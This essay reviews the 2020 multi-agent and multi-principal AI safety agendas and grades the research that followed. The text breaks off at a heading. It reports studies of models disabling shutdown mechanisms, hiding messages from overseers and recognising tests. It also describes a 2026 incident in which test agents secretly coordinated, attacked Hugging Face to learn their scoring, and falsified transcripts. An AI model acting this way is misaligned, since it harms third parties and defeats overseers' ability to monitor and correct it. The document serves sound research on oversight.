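# The 2020 research agendas on multi-agent and multi-principal AI safety, and what came of them

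## What did the two agendas of 2020 ask researchers to do?

Multi-agent AI safety is the study of harms that arise when several AI systems act in the same environment. Multi-principal safety focuses on an AI agent's principals, the people or institutions on whose behalf it acts. One agent may have many principals who want different things. Economists and political scientists have long studied bargaining, voting and conflict, and computer scientists were building negotiating software agents in the 1990s. But technical research on catastrophic risk from AI mostly started with the case of one person who gives one machine a task and wants it to do what the person meant.

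In 2020 two long documents asked researchers to look past that starting point. In June, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) set out 29 research directions, sorted by how many people and how many AI systems each involves. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley and David Krueger at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in existential safety (the prevention of human extinction) and wanted technical problems to start on. They did not try to show that extinction was likely, and they declined to rank the directions.

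In December, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) addressed the whole field of AI, and machine learning in particular. Allan Dafoe was at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and his seven co-authors were at DeepMind. They prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The workshop's announcement, *Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020), called for papers on subjects from multi-agent learning to negotiation and reputation. The workshop's programme included the political scientist James Fearon as well as computer scientists such as Peter Stone and Sarit Kraus.

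The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering, published its own agenda on cooperation and conflict in the same period. Jesse Clifton, who wrote it, focused on how powerful AI systems might end up in destructive conflict through threats, failed bargains and promises the other side cannot trust.

### Counting the humans and the machines

Critch and Krueger based their list on delegation, which means handing a task to one or more AI systems. They preferred this word to "alignment", the usual term for making a system behave according to someone's values, because alignment is hard to define when there are several people or several systems. It is unclear what an aligned system would do if its two owners disagreed, or whether one owner's ten systems must each be aligned or only the ten taken together. Researchers can count the people and systems involved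 in a delegation without answering either question.

Delegation falls into four categories, named by the number of humans and then the number of AI systems. In single/single delegation, one person relies on one system. A company that runs a fleet of robots is a case of single/multi delegation, and a committee that oversees one system for distributing electricity is a case of multi/single. Rival firms that each run their own trading programs in the same market are a case of multi/multi.

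Critch and Krueger count an institution as a single human if it is organised well enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but they leave open how to tell when that holds. They count AI systems separately if the systems run on separate computing units, with plenty of communication inside each unit and comparatively little between them. Two copies of one program that only exchange occasional messages therefore count as two systems.

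The same three human capacities need protecting in all these categories. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what it should do. Control is keeping or regaining hold of the situation when comprehension and instruction have failed, for instance by shutting the system down or dismantling it. Critch and Krueger compare the three to what a chief executive needs when dealing with an employee: some idea of what he can do, a way to explain what she wants, and the power to revoke his building access. Shutting a system down could be called a kind of instruction, but unlike ordinary instructions it overrides everything else.

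Crossing the four categories with the three capacities gives twelve cells, and the 29 directions fall into them very unevenly.

| Delegation | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Twelve directions concern one human and one system, and only nine involve more than one human. Critch and Krueger described problems that arise when one person controls many systems, but could not name any research direction that someone might start on. The list therefore offers the least in the areas its argument points to, probably because there was little existing work to build on in 2020.

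### Prepotence

The 29 directions are meant to reduce the danger of what Critch and Krueger call prepotent AI. Deploying a prepotent AI system or technology would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through the agricultural and industrial revolutions. No group of humans alive at the time could stop or reverse the transformation, even if every member of the group suddenly agreed to try. Being able to steer the change a little does not count as stopping it.

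An AI system could meet this definition without being more intelligent than people in general. Critch and Krueger name three abilities, any of which might be enough: doing science and engineering better than the world's experts combined, copying itself faster than civilisation can react, or talking nations into ceding their resources. They compare the second to a virus, which can destroy a much more intelligent host because it only has to beat the immune system. When Critch posted *ARCHES* on his website, he said one of his two goals in writing it was to introduce the concept of prepotence, because it is a weaker property than human-level AI but still enough for a substantial risk of extinction.

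The human fragility argument links prepotence to extinction. People need a narrow range of temperature, air, water and food, while machines already work under the sea and on Mars. Most possible states of the Earth would kill us, so a technology that transforms the planet irreversibly is likely to kill us too unless somebody takes care to prevent this. The weak point is the word "likely", which fits a transformation chosen more or less at random, and developers who want to survive do not choose that way. Critch and Krueger accept that coordinated effort would lower the risk but leave open by how much.

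The definition also counts any collection of automated decision-making units as an "AI system", whether or not the units cooperate, so a prepotent system can have several makers. Suppose one group deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, and another group independently releases open-source code that supplies it. The combination may be prepotent although neither group built a prepotent system, and neither had reason to check. Or suppose that companies run entirely by software come to mine, manufacture and trade with one another until they no longer need human customers or workers. Humanity would then have lost its bargaining power over that economy, even though no single party had deployed it.

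### How one user with one system becomes many of both

Critch and Krueger propose a "multiplicity thesis": soon after people learn to delegate effectively to a single powerful system, others will probably have incentives to acquire a share in its control, reproduce its capabilities, or both. This is their answer to the suggestion that researchers study the simple case first, because making a machine do what even one person wants is hard enough.

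They describe four pathways from one AI system with one human stakeholder to several systems or stakeholders. Outsiders will want to own or share control of anything with so much influence. The creators may also disagree with each other and become separate stakeholders, because partners who were never sure of success had little reason to agree beforehand on what to do with it. The number of systems can grow because the creators can make money by selling copies, and because competing research groups that see what the system can do have commercial and intellectual reasons to build their own.

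The pathways are not equally strong. Selling copies and imitating rivals are ordinary commerce, and only unusual secrecy or regulation would prevent them. Sharing control is less certain, because a government or company with a decisive lead might refuse to give others the share they want. This does not refute the thesis, which only concerns incentives. But it does make it safer to predict that there will be many AI systems than that many people will have a real say over any one of them.

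Critch and Krueger argue against waiting until there are many AI systems with many owners before studying how they interact. They distinguish the effect a piece of research has on later research from its effect once people deploy the result. Work on single/single delegation should help everyone understand the harder categories, but its success also makes systems useful enough to sell. A breakthrough that puts several systems in the hands of several owners would immediately create a multi/multi situation, and nobody would have designed those systems with their interactions in mind. Society usually learns from premature deployment by suffering the consequences, which it could not do if the consequence were extinction.

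If understanding the simple case helps researchers understand the complicated one, then even those who care about many systems and many owners have a decent reason to start with one system and one owner. The distinction does support the claim that research on the complicated cases must not fall too far behind.

How far is too far depends on how well people can manage without it, and Critch and Krueger present three views on this. The optimistic view is that institutions will coordinate the use of powerful systems by non-technical means, as they have done before. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only fourteen years after scientists discovered the damage. Engineers with no formal hierarchy settled the basic protocols of the internet by "rough consensus and running code".

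On the pessimistic view, technology advances faster than the people who use it can adapt. The examples are the First World War, in which armies faced machine guns and mustard gas with older tactics, and the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing trading algorithms helped cause a sudden plunge in the American stock market. Critch and Krueger add a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can think a thousand times faster than today. Science and diplomacy might flourish, or pollution and attempts to seize power might multiply before anybody could respond.

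Neither set of analogies proves much about AI, but together they suggest where the disagreement lies. Fourteen years was quick for diplomacy, and it was enough because the ozone layer thinned slowly. The flash crash was over before regulators could have responded. An optimist has to believe that harm from interacting AI systems will be more like damage to the ozone layer, visible early and slow to become irreversible.

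Critch and Krueger do not choose between the two forecasts. They make a precautionary value judgement, which they call multi/multi preparedness, that it is wise to think through the technical problems of many people delegating to many systems before the world is unstable enough to need the solutions. Few would object to that, because it commits them to so little. It doesn't specify how much work to do or what other safety work should be given up for it, and one could equally call it wise to prepare for almost any serious danger. Justifying a large programme requires a further premise, either that the pessimists are probably right or that the research is cheap.

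### Cooperation as a research problem

Dafoe and colleagues arrived at some of the same problems without starting from the risk of human extinction. They define Cooperative AI as AI research aimed at helping individuals, whether humans or machines, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Their examples range from cars merging on a busy road to governments preparing for the next pandemic.

The basic vocabulary comes from game theory. In a common-interest game, whatever helps one party helps all. For example, two drivers who meet on an empty road do not care whether they both keep left or both keep right, as long as they make the same choice. In a mixed-motive game, the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell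 is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Row defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column. So if both players reason correctly, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. A game like this, in which each player gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate, is called a social dilemma.

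Talking does not help here, because neither player lacks information, but a conditional commitment does. If Row can bind itself to cooperate if and only if Column cooperates, Column gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it will cooperate. Repeating the game can also sustain cooperation. Suppose that each round is followed by another with probability δ, and that each player answers a single defection by defecting for ever. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3/(1 − δ) to each player. A player who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Cooperation is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, which means that δ must be at least one half.

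Dafoe and colleagues use small games like this one to introduce the four groups of capabilities that organise their agenda:

- Understanding means taking into account the consequences of actions and the behaviour, beliefs and preferences of others. Two researchers would both gain from working together on a certain problem, but one of them, not knowing that the other prefers it, picks a different problem and both lose.
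- Communication matters when the parties know each other's preferences and still have more than one stable outcome to choose from. Two hunters can catch a stag together or settle separately for hares, and the one who says "stag" and is believed has solved the problem for both.
- Commitment is the ability to make credible promises and threats. A driver who wants to cross several busy lanes may need to assure the car behind that it will keep moving and not stop in the gap.
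- Institutions are the rules, norms and formal bodies that change the game itself, such as congestion charges, reputation systems or courts.

"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" argued that machine learning had focused on the wrong games. The field's celebrated results were in chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft, where one side's gain is the other's loss, leaving nothing to cooperate about. The paper checked this impression by sorting publications by keyword and comparing citations. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), about 10 to 15 percent of the citations to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, against 2 percent in economics and 4 percent in other multi-agent research. The paper calls the keywords a rough proxy. It also grants that researchers had a good reason to choose two-player games of pure conflict, which are mathematically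 tractable in a way that most other games are not. It cites a classification of 144 elementary two-player games, the vast majority of which contain some common interest. The classification doesn't measure how often each kind of game occurs in the real world, but the paper states a belief that pure conflict is relatively rare there too.

The agenda's most useful distinction for what followed is between vertical and horizontal coordination. In a vertical problem, a human's wishes take priority and the task is to make a machine serve them. Alignment and most human-machine interaction research address vertical problems. In a horizontal problem, the preferences of two or more principals all count, and none of them may simply overrule the rest. If every self-driving car served its passenger perfectly, the vertical problem would be solved, but the cars would still have to settle who merges first.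 In the terms of Dafoe and colleagues, successful alignment gives the human and the machine a pure common interest, which is an edge case among problems of cooperation. Bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment become relevant when there is a second principal.

The distinction between vertical and horizontal problems differs from Critch and Krueger's categories. Single/single delegation is vertical and multi/multi delegation contains horizontal problems, but a single owner with a hundred systems has many agents and only one principal. Coordinating those systems may be extremely difficult without being a horizontal problem in this sense. The two agendas overlap most in cases with several humans, for which ARCHES has the fewest research directions.

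Both agendas also worry that cooperation can harm whoever is left out. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of sellers who collude on prices, and warn that knowing how to make a credible promise is close to knowing how to make a credible threat. They still hypothesize that large and widely spread gains in cooperative skill do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out between rivals while gains in cooperative skill add up. This depends heavily on the gains being widely spread, and Critch and Krueger fear an uneven version in which machines learn to cooperate very well with one another and humans have no place in the arrangement.

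### Judging what followed

Three questions about each listed problem need separate answers: did anyone work on it, did that work come from the agenda, and did it solve the problem? Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of their directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety, and for most of them they could cite work already under way, so a large literature is weak evidence of influence. Better evidence would be a citation that contributes to a paper's argument, or a grant from an organisation founded to carry out the agenda. Influence is hard to trace even between the two agendas, since Dafoe and colleagues mention ARCHES in a footnote and thank Critch for his comments. It is often even harder to tell whether a problem has been solved, because few were listed with a test for success.

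Five grades describe what became of a problem. The grades are judgements, and some problems could reasonably be given either of two grades. The illustrations show what outcome would fit each grade.

- Answered: someone produced a method or result that does what the agenda asked. One ARCHES direction calls for calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90 percent of the statements to which a system gives a 90 percent probability turn out true. Systems that passed this test reliably, on unfamiliar subjects too, would answer it.
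- Sustained: researchers kept working on recognisably the same problem for years without finishing it. Preference learning, in which a system infers what a person wants, would belong here if methods kept improving while people remained unable to state their wishes completely.
- Reframed: work continued, but a change in technology altered the question. Critch and Krueger wanted humans to be able to read the messages that AI systems send one another. For agents that invent their own codes during training, the difficulty is translation. For language-model agents, which can write to each other in English, it becomes whether the English means what it appears to mean.
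- Absorbed by another field: the problem made progress under another name, among people with their own reasons to care. Transparency, the inspection of a system's inner workings, already had an active research community in 2020 and would have grown without either agenda.
- Little followed: a search turns up hardly any work that takes the problem as stated. A candidate is the proposal that a committee overseeing an AI system should be able to discuss shutting it down without the system finding out.

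## What came of the ARCHES directions for a single human overseer?

Twenty of the 29 directions in ARCHES concern one human overseeing either a single AI system (Directions 1 to 12) or several (Directions 13 to 20). Most of the first twelve were already established fields when Critch and Krueger listed them, but they are a useful baseline for the multi-agent directions. Each row of the table covers a whole field, so the grades are rough.

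| Direction | Grade | Course since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and explainability | Absorbed | Interpretability researchers look for meaningful patterns inside language models |
| 2. Calibrated confidence reports | Sustained | Language models can estimate their own accuracy, but less reliably on unfamiliar subjects |
| 3. Formal verification | Absorbed | Proofs cover networks far smaller than a leading language model |
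| 4. AI-assisted deliberation | Reframed | Chatbots do this daily, and the worry is whether they mislead |
| 5. Models of bounded rationality | Reframed | Scaling laws predict a model's error from its computing budget, without a theory of rationality |
| 6. Preference learning | Sustained | Human ratings became a standard part of training |
| 7. Human belief inference | Reframed | Researchers test whether language models can track what people believe |
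| 8. Human cognitive models | Absorbed | Cognitive scientists build them, sometimes out of language models |
| 9. Shutdown and handoff | Absorbed | Engineers design handoffs product by product, for instance for cars |
| 10. Corrigibility | Sustained | Researchers now test real models for resistance to shutdown |
| 11. Deference to humans | Reframed | Agents ask permission, and the difficulty is when they should |
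| 12. Open-source equilibria | Sustained | A small group of theorists studies agents that can read each other's code |

On transparency, Critch and Krueger wanted tools for looking inside AI systems as well as explanations of individual decisions. They insisted that an explanation must reflect the reasoning that produced the decision, because rewarding a system for convincing explanations would amount to training it to deceive people whenever it was wrong. People can now easily get explanations from language models, but those explanations are hard to trust. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models became more likely to choose (A), and their step-by-step explanations justified that choice without mentioning the pattern. Researchers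 who inspect networks directly have learned to link some internal patterns to concepts, but they are still far from being able to certify a whole system as safe before deployment.

Preference learning went furthest in practice. In the standard method, people compare two answers to the same request, and a separate model learns to give each answer a score r that predicts their choices. It estimates the probability that a person prefers answer A to B as 1/(1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores give 50 percent and a two-point lead gives about 88 percent. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger without this training.

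Critch and Krueger had set the harder task of telling a person's wishes apart from their mistakes. A rater who prefers a confident wrong answer because he missed the error teaches the model to give such answers. The method also combines many raters' judgments into one score, which hides the disagreements that research on value aggregation tries to address.

Research on corrigibility has made less progress. A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. Critch and Krueger describe a proposal to leave the system uncertain about its own goal. Suppose an action is worth 10 to the user with probability one half and −8 otherwise, and the user knows which. Acting at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 8 = 1 on average. Letting the user veto the action is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. A system that aims to satisfy its user's preferences therefore does better by leaving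 the off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the system is certain the action is good, and Critch and Krueger note that badly specified uncertainty can also make the system resist being switched off.

Developers do not build language models around this kind of calculation. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, found that several leading models sometimes disabled a mechanism that would have stopped them before they finished a simple task. Some did so even when instructed not to interfere. How often they did this depended heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions, so it is hard to say whether the models were protecting themselves or just finishing the job.

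### One owner and a great many agents

Directions 13 to 20 concern one owner with several AI systems. In July 2026, an accident at OpenAI produced unusually detailed evidence about these directions. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills using tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another and from the internet. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes most of what followed to an internal research model running with reduced safeguards.

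According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Some test tasks were accidentally impossible, and the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored.

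Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR says it marked every redaction that mattered to its conclusions.

### Coordination, language and relationships

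In Direction 13, rigorous coordination models, Critch and Krueger called for a theory of teamwork among several AI systems that share one objective. They wanted it to be as exact as the standard theory of a single decision-maker, in which an agent maximises its expected utility. It would include messages between agents and norms that restrain each agent for the good of the group. They suggested starting from a framework in which every agent sees only part of the world, chooses its own actions and receives the same reward as the others. The problem is to find policies π₁, …, πₙ, one for each agent, that together maximise the expected total reward, when each policy can use only what its own agent has seen.

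Multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers kept training teams in this framework, mostly producing methods that score well on benchmarks. Theorems about whether a group is safe are rarer. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) discusses one theoretical result, by Naumov and Tao (2025), about outcomes that several agents could each have prevented. Giving a single agent authority over the outcome can avoid this shared blame. Other researchers have looked for general patterns through experiments. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. Every team structure did worse than a single agent on tasks that had to be done in strict sequence.

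These pieces are useful, but none lets an engineer prove that a particular group of agents will stay within bounds. The agents in the OpenAI incident developed their own norms, including conventions for who owned a piece of work and who could veto it. Researchers have done sustained work on Direction 13, but the theory ARCHES asked for is still missing.

Language models changed Direction 14, interpretable machine language, more than any other direction. Critch and Krueger suggested penalising agents for messages a person could not understand, or pushing the agents' invented signals towards human language. Language-model agents write in human language from the start, so the concern is now that a readable message may hide other information. Critch and Krueger mention this danger, which is called steganography.

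Mathew, Matthews and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, tested whether language models would learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking text without being told to. They put models in situations where passing on certain information earned a reward but doing so openly brought a penalty. Some models learned to hide the information, and their messages could get past an overseer who was looking for them and survive paraphrasing. A message that survives paraphrasing must lie at least partly in what the text says rather than in its exact wording, which makes it much harder to filter out. The experiment shows that training pressure can produce hidden communication, but not how often ordinary training does so.

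The OpenAI incident points to a more ordinary difficulty, which is that people can misread agents' messages even when the agents aren't hiding anything. The agents wrote in recognisable English words, but so tersely that METR's investigators expected other agents to be confused. The other agents often seemed to understand at once, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. The investigators thought one recurring word meant a stage in a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Direction 14 is a clear case of reframing.

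Direction 15, relationship taxonomy and detection, is to develop better descriptions of how agents relate to each other than "cooperative" and "competitive", and ways to notice when a dangerous relationship is forming. One scenario is an unexpected coalition of AI systems that takes power away from people. Later classifications mostly sort failures instead of relationships. For example, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) groups the observed failures into flaws in system design, misalignment between agents and gaps in checking the work.

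Experiments after the incident examined how coalitions start. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) reproduced the first step, in which agents that cannot finish a task ask others for help on a channel nobody assigned to them. In one control condition, none of 70 agents did so. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a separate reproduction, added one sentence to the agents' instructions, telling them they had been trained to collaborate when it was helpful. The agents then contacted other agents much more often. The paper calls this crude evidence, and a sentence in a prompt is a poor substitute for training, but the result suggests that the same disposition may produce both the teamwork developers want and the coalitions they fear.

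Detection was the weaker half of this direction in practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. The company had found the relationship between the agents two weeks before the attack, but had no agreed way to judge how dangerous it was. This direction also counts as reframed, because the work moved from classifying the games that simple learners play to diagnosing the failures of working agent teams.

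### Managers and workers

Direction 16, interpretable hierarchical reporting, proposes that AI systems work in a chain of command like a company's, with some acting as middle managers and writing reports that humans can read. If each manager can supervise eight others, three layers cover 512 systems, while the person at the top still reads only eight reports. Critch and Krueger hoped that this easier oversight would spare governments and companies a choice between slow systems they could supervise and fast ones they could not.

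Systems with this structure are now common. In an orchestrator-and-worker system, one language-model agent splits a job into parts, hands each part to a worker agent and combines the results. Developers build these systems mainly because they expect better performance, and the workers' reports usually go to the orchestrator without a human reading them along the way. Critch and Krueger had warned that if institutions didn't have people read the reports, the hierarchy would make AI systems more capable but add very little to their safety.

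Srinivasan and colleagues tested how working in such a team affects safety. A manager agent divided a programming job among eight coder agents, and for comparison a single agent running the same model did the whole job. In one task, the program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its assigned goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

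The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first goal meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Even with the other 73 discharged at $500 each, the average cost would be $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many missed cases to accept to save money.

With all five models, the team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, 36 for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The most capable model did not have the largest gap on every task. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the others. A developer cannot predict a team's behaviour from tests of one agent, or even from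 tests of the same team on another task.

The attempts to close the gap bear directly on Direction 16. On the sepsis task, having the manager review each coder's output did not work, and neither did requiring coders to report any safety concern to the manager. A combination of two measures worked best. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

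Reporting upwards probably failed because the coders had little to report. Each looked after its own part, and teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data and notice the harm. When agents in a team noticed it, they were also less likely to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. When Srinivasan and colleagues controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant.

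That analysis depends on another language model's reading of the transcripts, which may have been biased because the model had information about how each run ended. The same explanation fitted the news task less well. All five models came from Anthropic, where two of the four authors work. Even so, the result fits what sociologists have found in human organisations, and it adds the condition, missing from the 2020 proposal, that somebody in the hierarchy has to be responsible for looking at the whole.

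Hierarchies can also form without anyone designing them. During the incident, one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. Many recipients passed work further down. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this one. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) used the episode to ask what similar agents might achieve if someone deliberately assigned them a worthwhile problem. Agent engineering absorbed Direction 16, and its practitioners have built the hierarchy but have had less reason to include human readers in it.

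In Direction 17, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, an AI system that lacks information asks the level above it in the same hierarchy. Critch and Krueger preferred to have people answering at most levels, not only at the top. This would keep people employed and practised, and would ensure that someone could be held legally accountable. The technical difficulty is using limited human attention efficiently.

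Research on this difficulty has continued under the name "scalable oversight". In *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a language model to criticise summaries, and its criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. METR's investigators needed help of this kind in 2026. They could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. It is harder to persuade companies to put people at most levels, because companies largely use agents to get by with fewer people.

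### Purposes, ethics and copies

An AI system can take part in making another, and Direction 18, purpose inheritance, asks how to ensure that a safe system has safe descendants. Critch and Krueger call a purpose heritable if a system's actions and the collective actions of its descendants both serve that purpose. They lacked a good definition of "creating a descendant", which had to cover accidental as well as deliberate creation. Earlier theorists had tried to prove that a system could trust its successors, but ran into the difficulties logical systems have in reasoning about themselves.

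Language models let researchers study part of the problem by experiment, because developers often train one model on text written by another. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything suspicious from the sequences and trained a second model on them, which then showed a stronger preference for owls than before. This happened only when both models started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies also passed between models this way, so a developer who filters training text for visible signs of them may still pass them on.

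In the OpenAI incident, the agent that set up the main message board passed its notes to a later agent with the same task and a larger budget, and the later agent continued the effort to cheat. The 2020 definition of purpose inheritance misses this case because neither agent had created the other. Research on purpose inheritance has shifted from proofs about successors to experiments on what training data transmits.

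Direction 19, human-compatible ethics learning, assumes that some human values do not fit into anyone's list of preferences. For example, people refrain from things because it would be bad if everybody did them. Critch and Krueger suggested that researchers might discover principles of cooperation from scratch, such as loyalty or reciprocity towards those who allowed a system to exist, and then test whether these were enough for living with humans. An AI system might also arrive at a principle against acquiring too much power.

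Developers have mostly taken the simpler approach of writing the principles down. Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which Srinivasan and colleagues used to choose the eight ethical dimensions on which they scored teams of agents writing consulting proposals. With one of the older models, the teams scored clearly worse than a single agent. This direction is graded "reframed", though with less confidence than Direction 14. Developers can instruct a model in writing to be loyal or fair, but that doesn't answer the original question of whether such principles would emerge among cooperating agents and extend to people.

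Direction 20, self-indication uncertainty, concerns an AI system that cannot tell which of its copies it is. The same program may be running in a test, in real use or on a hacker's computer. Critch and Krueger thought this uncertainty might be useful, because a system that suspects it is in a test has a reason to obey a shutdown command if disobedience would keep it from ever reaching the real world. They also warned that a system that can recognise a test may behave well only during the test.

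Later research has mostly concerned the danger. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed models a mixture of test material and real use. Given one example of each, the best model would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human comparison group. Agents in the *OpenAI-HuggingFace* reproduction often considered that they might be in a test or an artificial task, but they rarely suspected a test of their alignment. The paper suggests that the kind of test matters, because an agent that thinks someone is measuring its abilities may hack more persistently.

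The July incident weakens the hopeful half of the argument. The agents knew they were in a test and wrongly believed that an automatic grader would check their transcripts for cheating, so many looked for ways to falsify the record. METR found falsified entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, all of them small trials. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a short summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Believing that they are being watched encourages agents to behave well only if good behaviour looks like the best way to pass. Direction 20 has been reframed. Critch and Krueger wanted to build this uncertainty into AI systems, but researchers now mostly study what systems do when they have resolved it.

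### Shutting down a group

Critch and Krueger left single/multi control, the task of stopping or recovering many systems that serve one person, to future researchers. The closest existing work they found was in network administration, where engineers have patented ways to shut down a faulty machine without disturbing the rest. Those machines follow fixed protocols, whereas AI agents learn much of their behaviour. It is also unclear what shutting down an agent means if it can first copy its code elsewhere.

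They give two warnings about shutting down a group of agents. First, a shutdown procedure that is safe for each agent alone may be unsafe for all of them together, just as a hospital can manage with one doctor off sick but not with every doctor off sick. Second, a shutdown may miss some of the agents, and actions that were safe while the whole group was working can become dangerous without the rest. For example, a routine takeoff becomes dangerous if all the air traffic controllers have stopped work.

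The incident of July 2026 provides little evidence about the first warning, because nobody depended on the test agents and OpenAI could have stopped them all without harm. It did include a partial shutdown, apparently by accident, early on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the message board stopped at the same moment while others kept running. METR does not know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. The shutdown was probably not a response to the attack, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the company's first detection of suspicious internal activity connected with the attack to 19 July and its first containment measures to 20 July.

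The remaining agents did not become more dangerous. Activity fell sharply, and Hugging Face locked out those still in its systems on 13 July. Some of them considered how to regain access, while others decided to wait. In the example of the pilots, the people who stop work keep everyone else safe, whereas the agents that stopped here included all eleven that METR's analysis had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. A partial shutdown can therefore make things better or worse, depending on what the stopped agents were doing for the others. An operator can know this only by understanding how the group is organised, so Direction 15 is a precondition for the control work that ARCHES left open.

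Stopping the agents also did not remove the reasons they had acted this way. Greenblatt notes that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. In early July OpenAI paused a number of tests after a security investigation, and on 6 July it replaced the shared system agents had been using to leave each other messages, which erased the messages. It let the tests restart the next day. By the evening of 8 July, new agents, some with impossible tasks, had found one another again.

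## Did research take up the problem of one AI system serving many people?

Directions 21 to 25 of ARCHES concern several people who share one AI system. Critch and Krueger mostly imagined a committee, for instance one in which rival institutions jointly oversee a system that distributes electricity. They hoped that the chance to share a system would weaken the incentive to race for sole control of one, and that a committee would be less likely than a single institution to take reckless risks. The directions ask for the following:

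- Direction 21, privacy for operating committees: overseers should be able to discuss the system, including whether to shut it down, without the system finding out or acting on what it learns.
- Direction 22, modelling human committee deliberation: the system should be able to work out what the committee would decide in a much longer meeting, allowing for how much authority each member has.
- Direction 23, moderating human belief disagreements: a service should help overseers get to the bottom of their disagreements about facts.
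- Direction 24, resolving planning disagreements: when people cannot settle their differences, the system should find a plan they will all accept anyway.
- Direction 25, shareable execution control: each party should have some direct control over whether and how the system runs.

Researchers have done a great deal of work on conflicting values (Direction 24) and much less on committees and shared control, probably because language models made disagreement a practical problem in a different setting. A company trains one model on the judgments of many raters, then offers it to millions of strangers who have no committee to represent them. Research on making one system serve people with different values became known as pluralistic alignment.

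### What preference training does with disagreement

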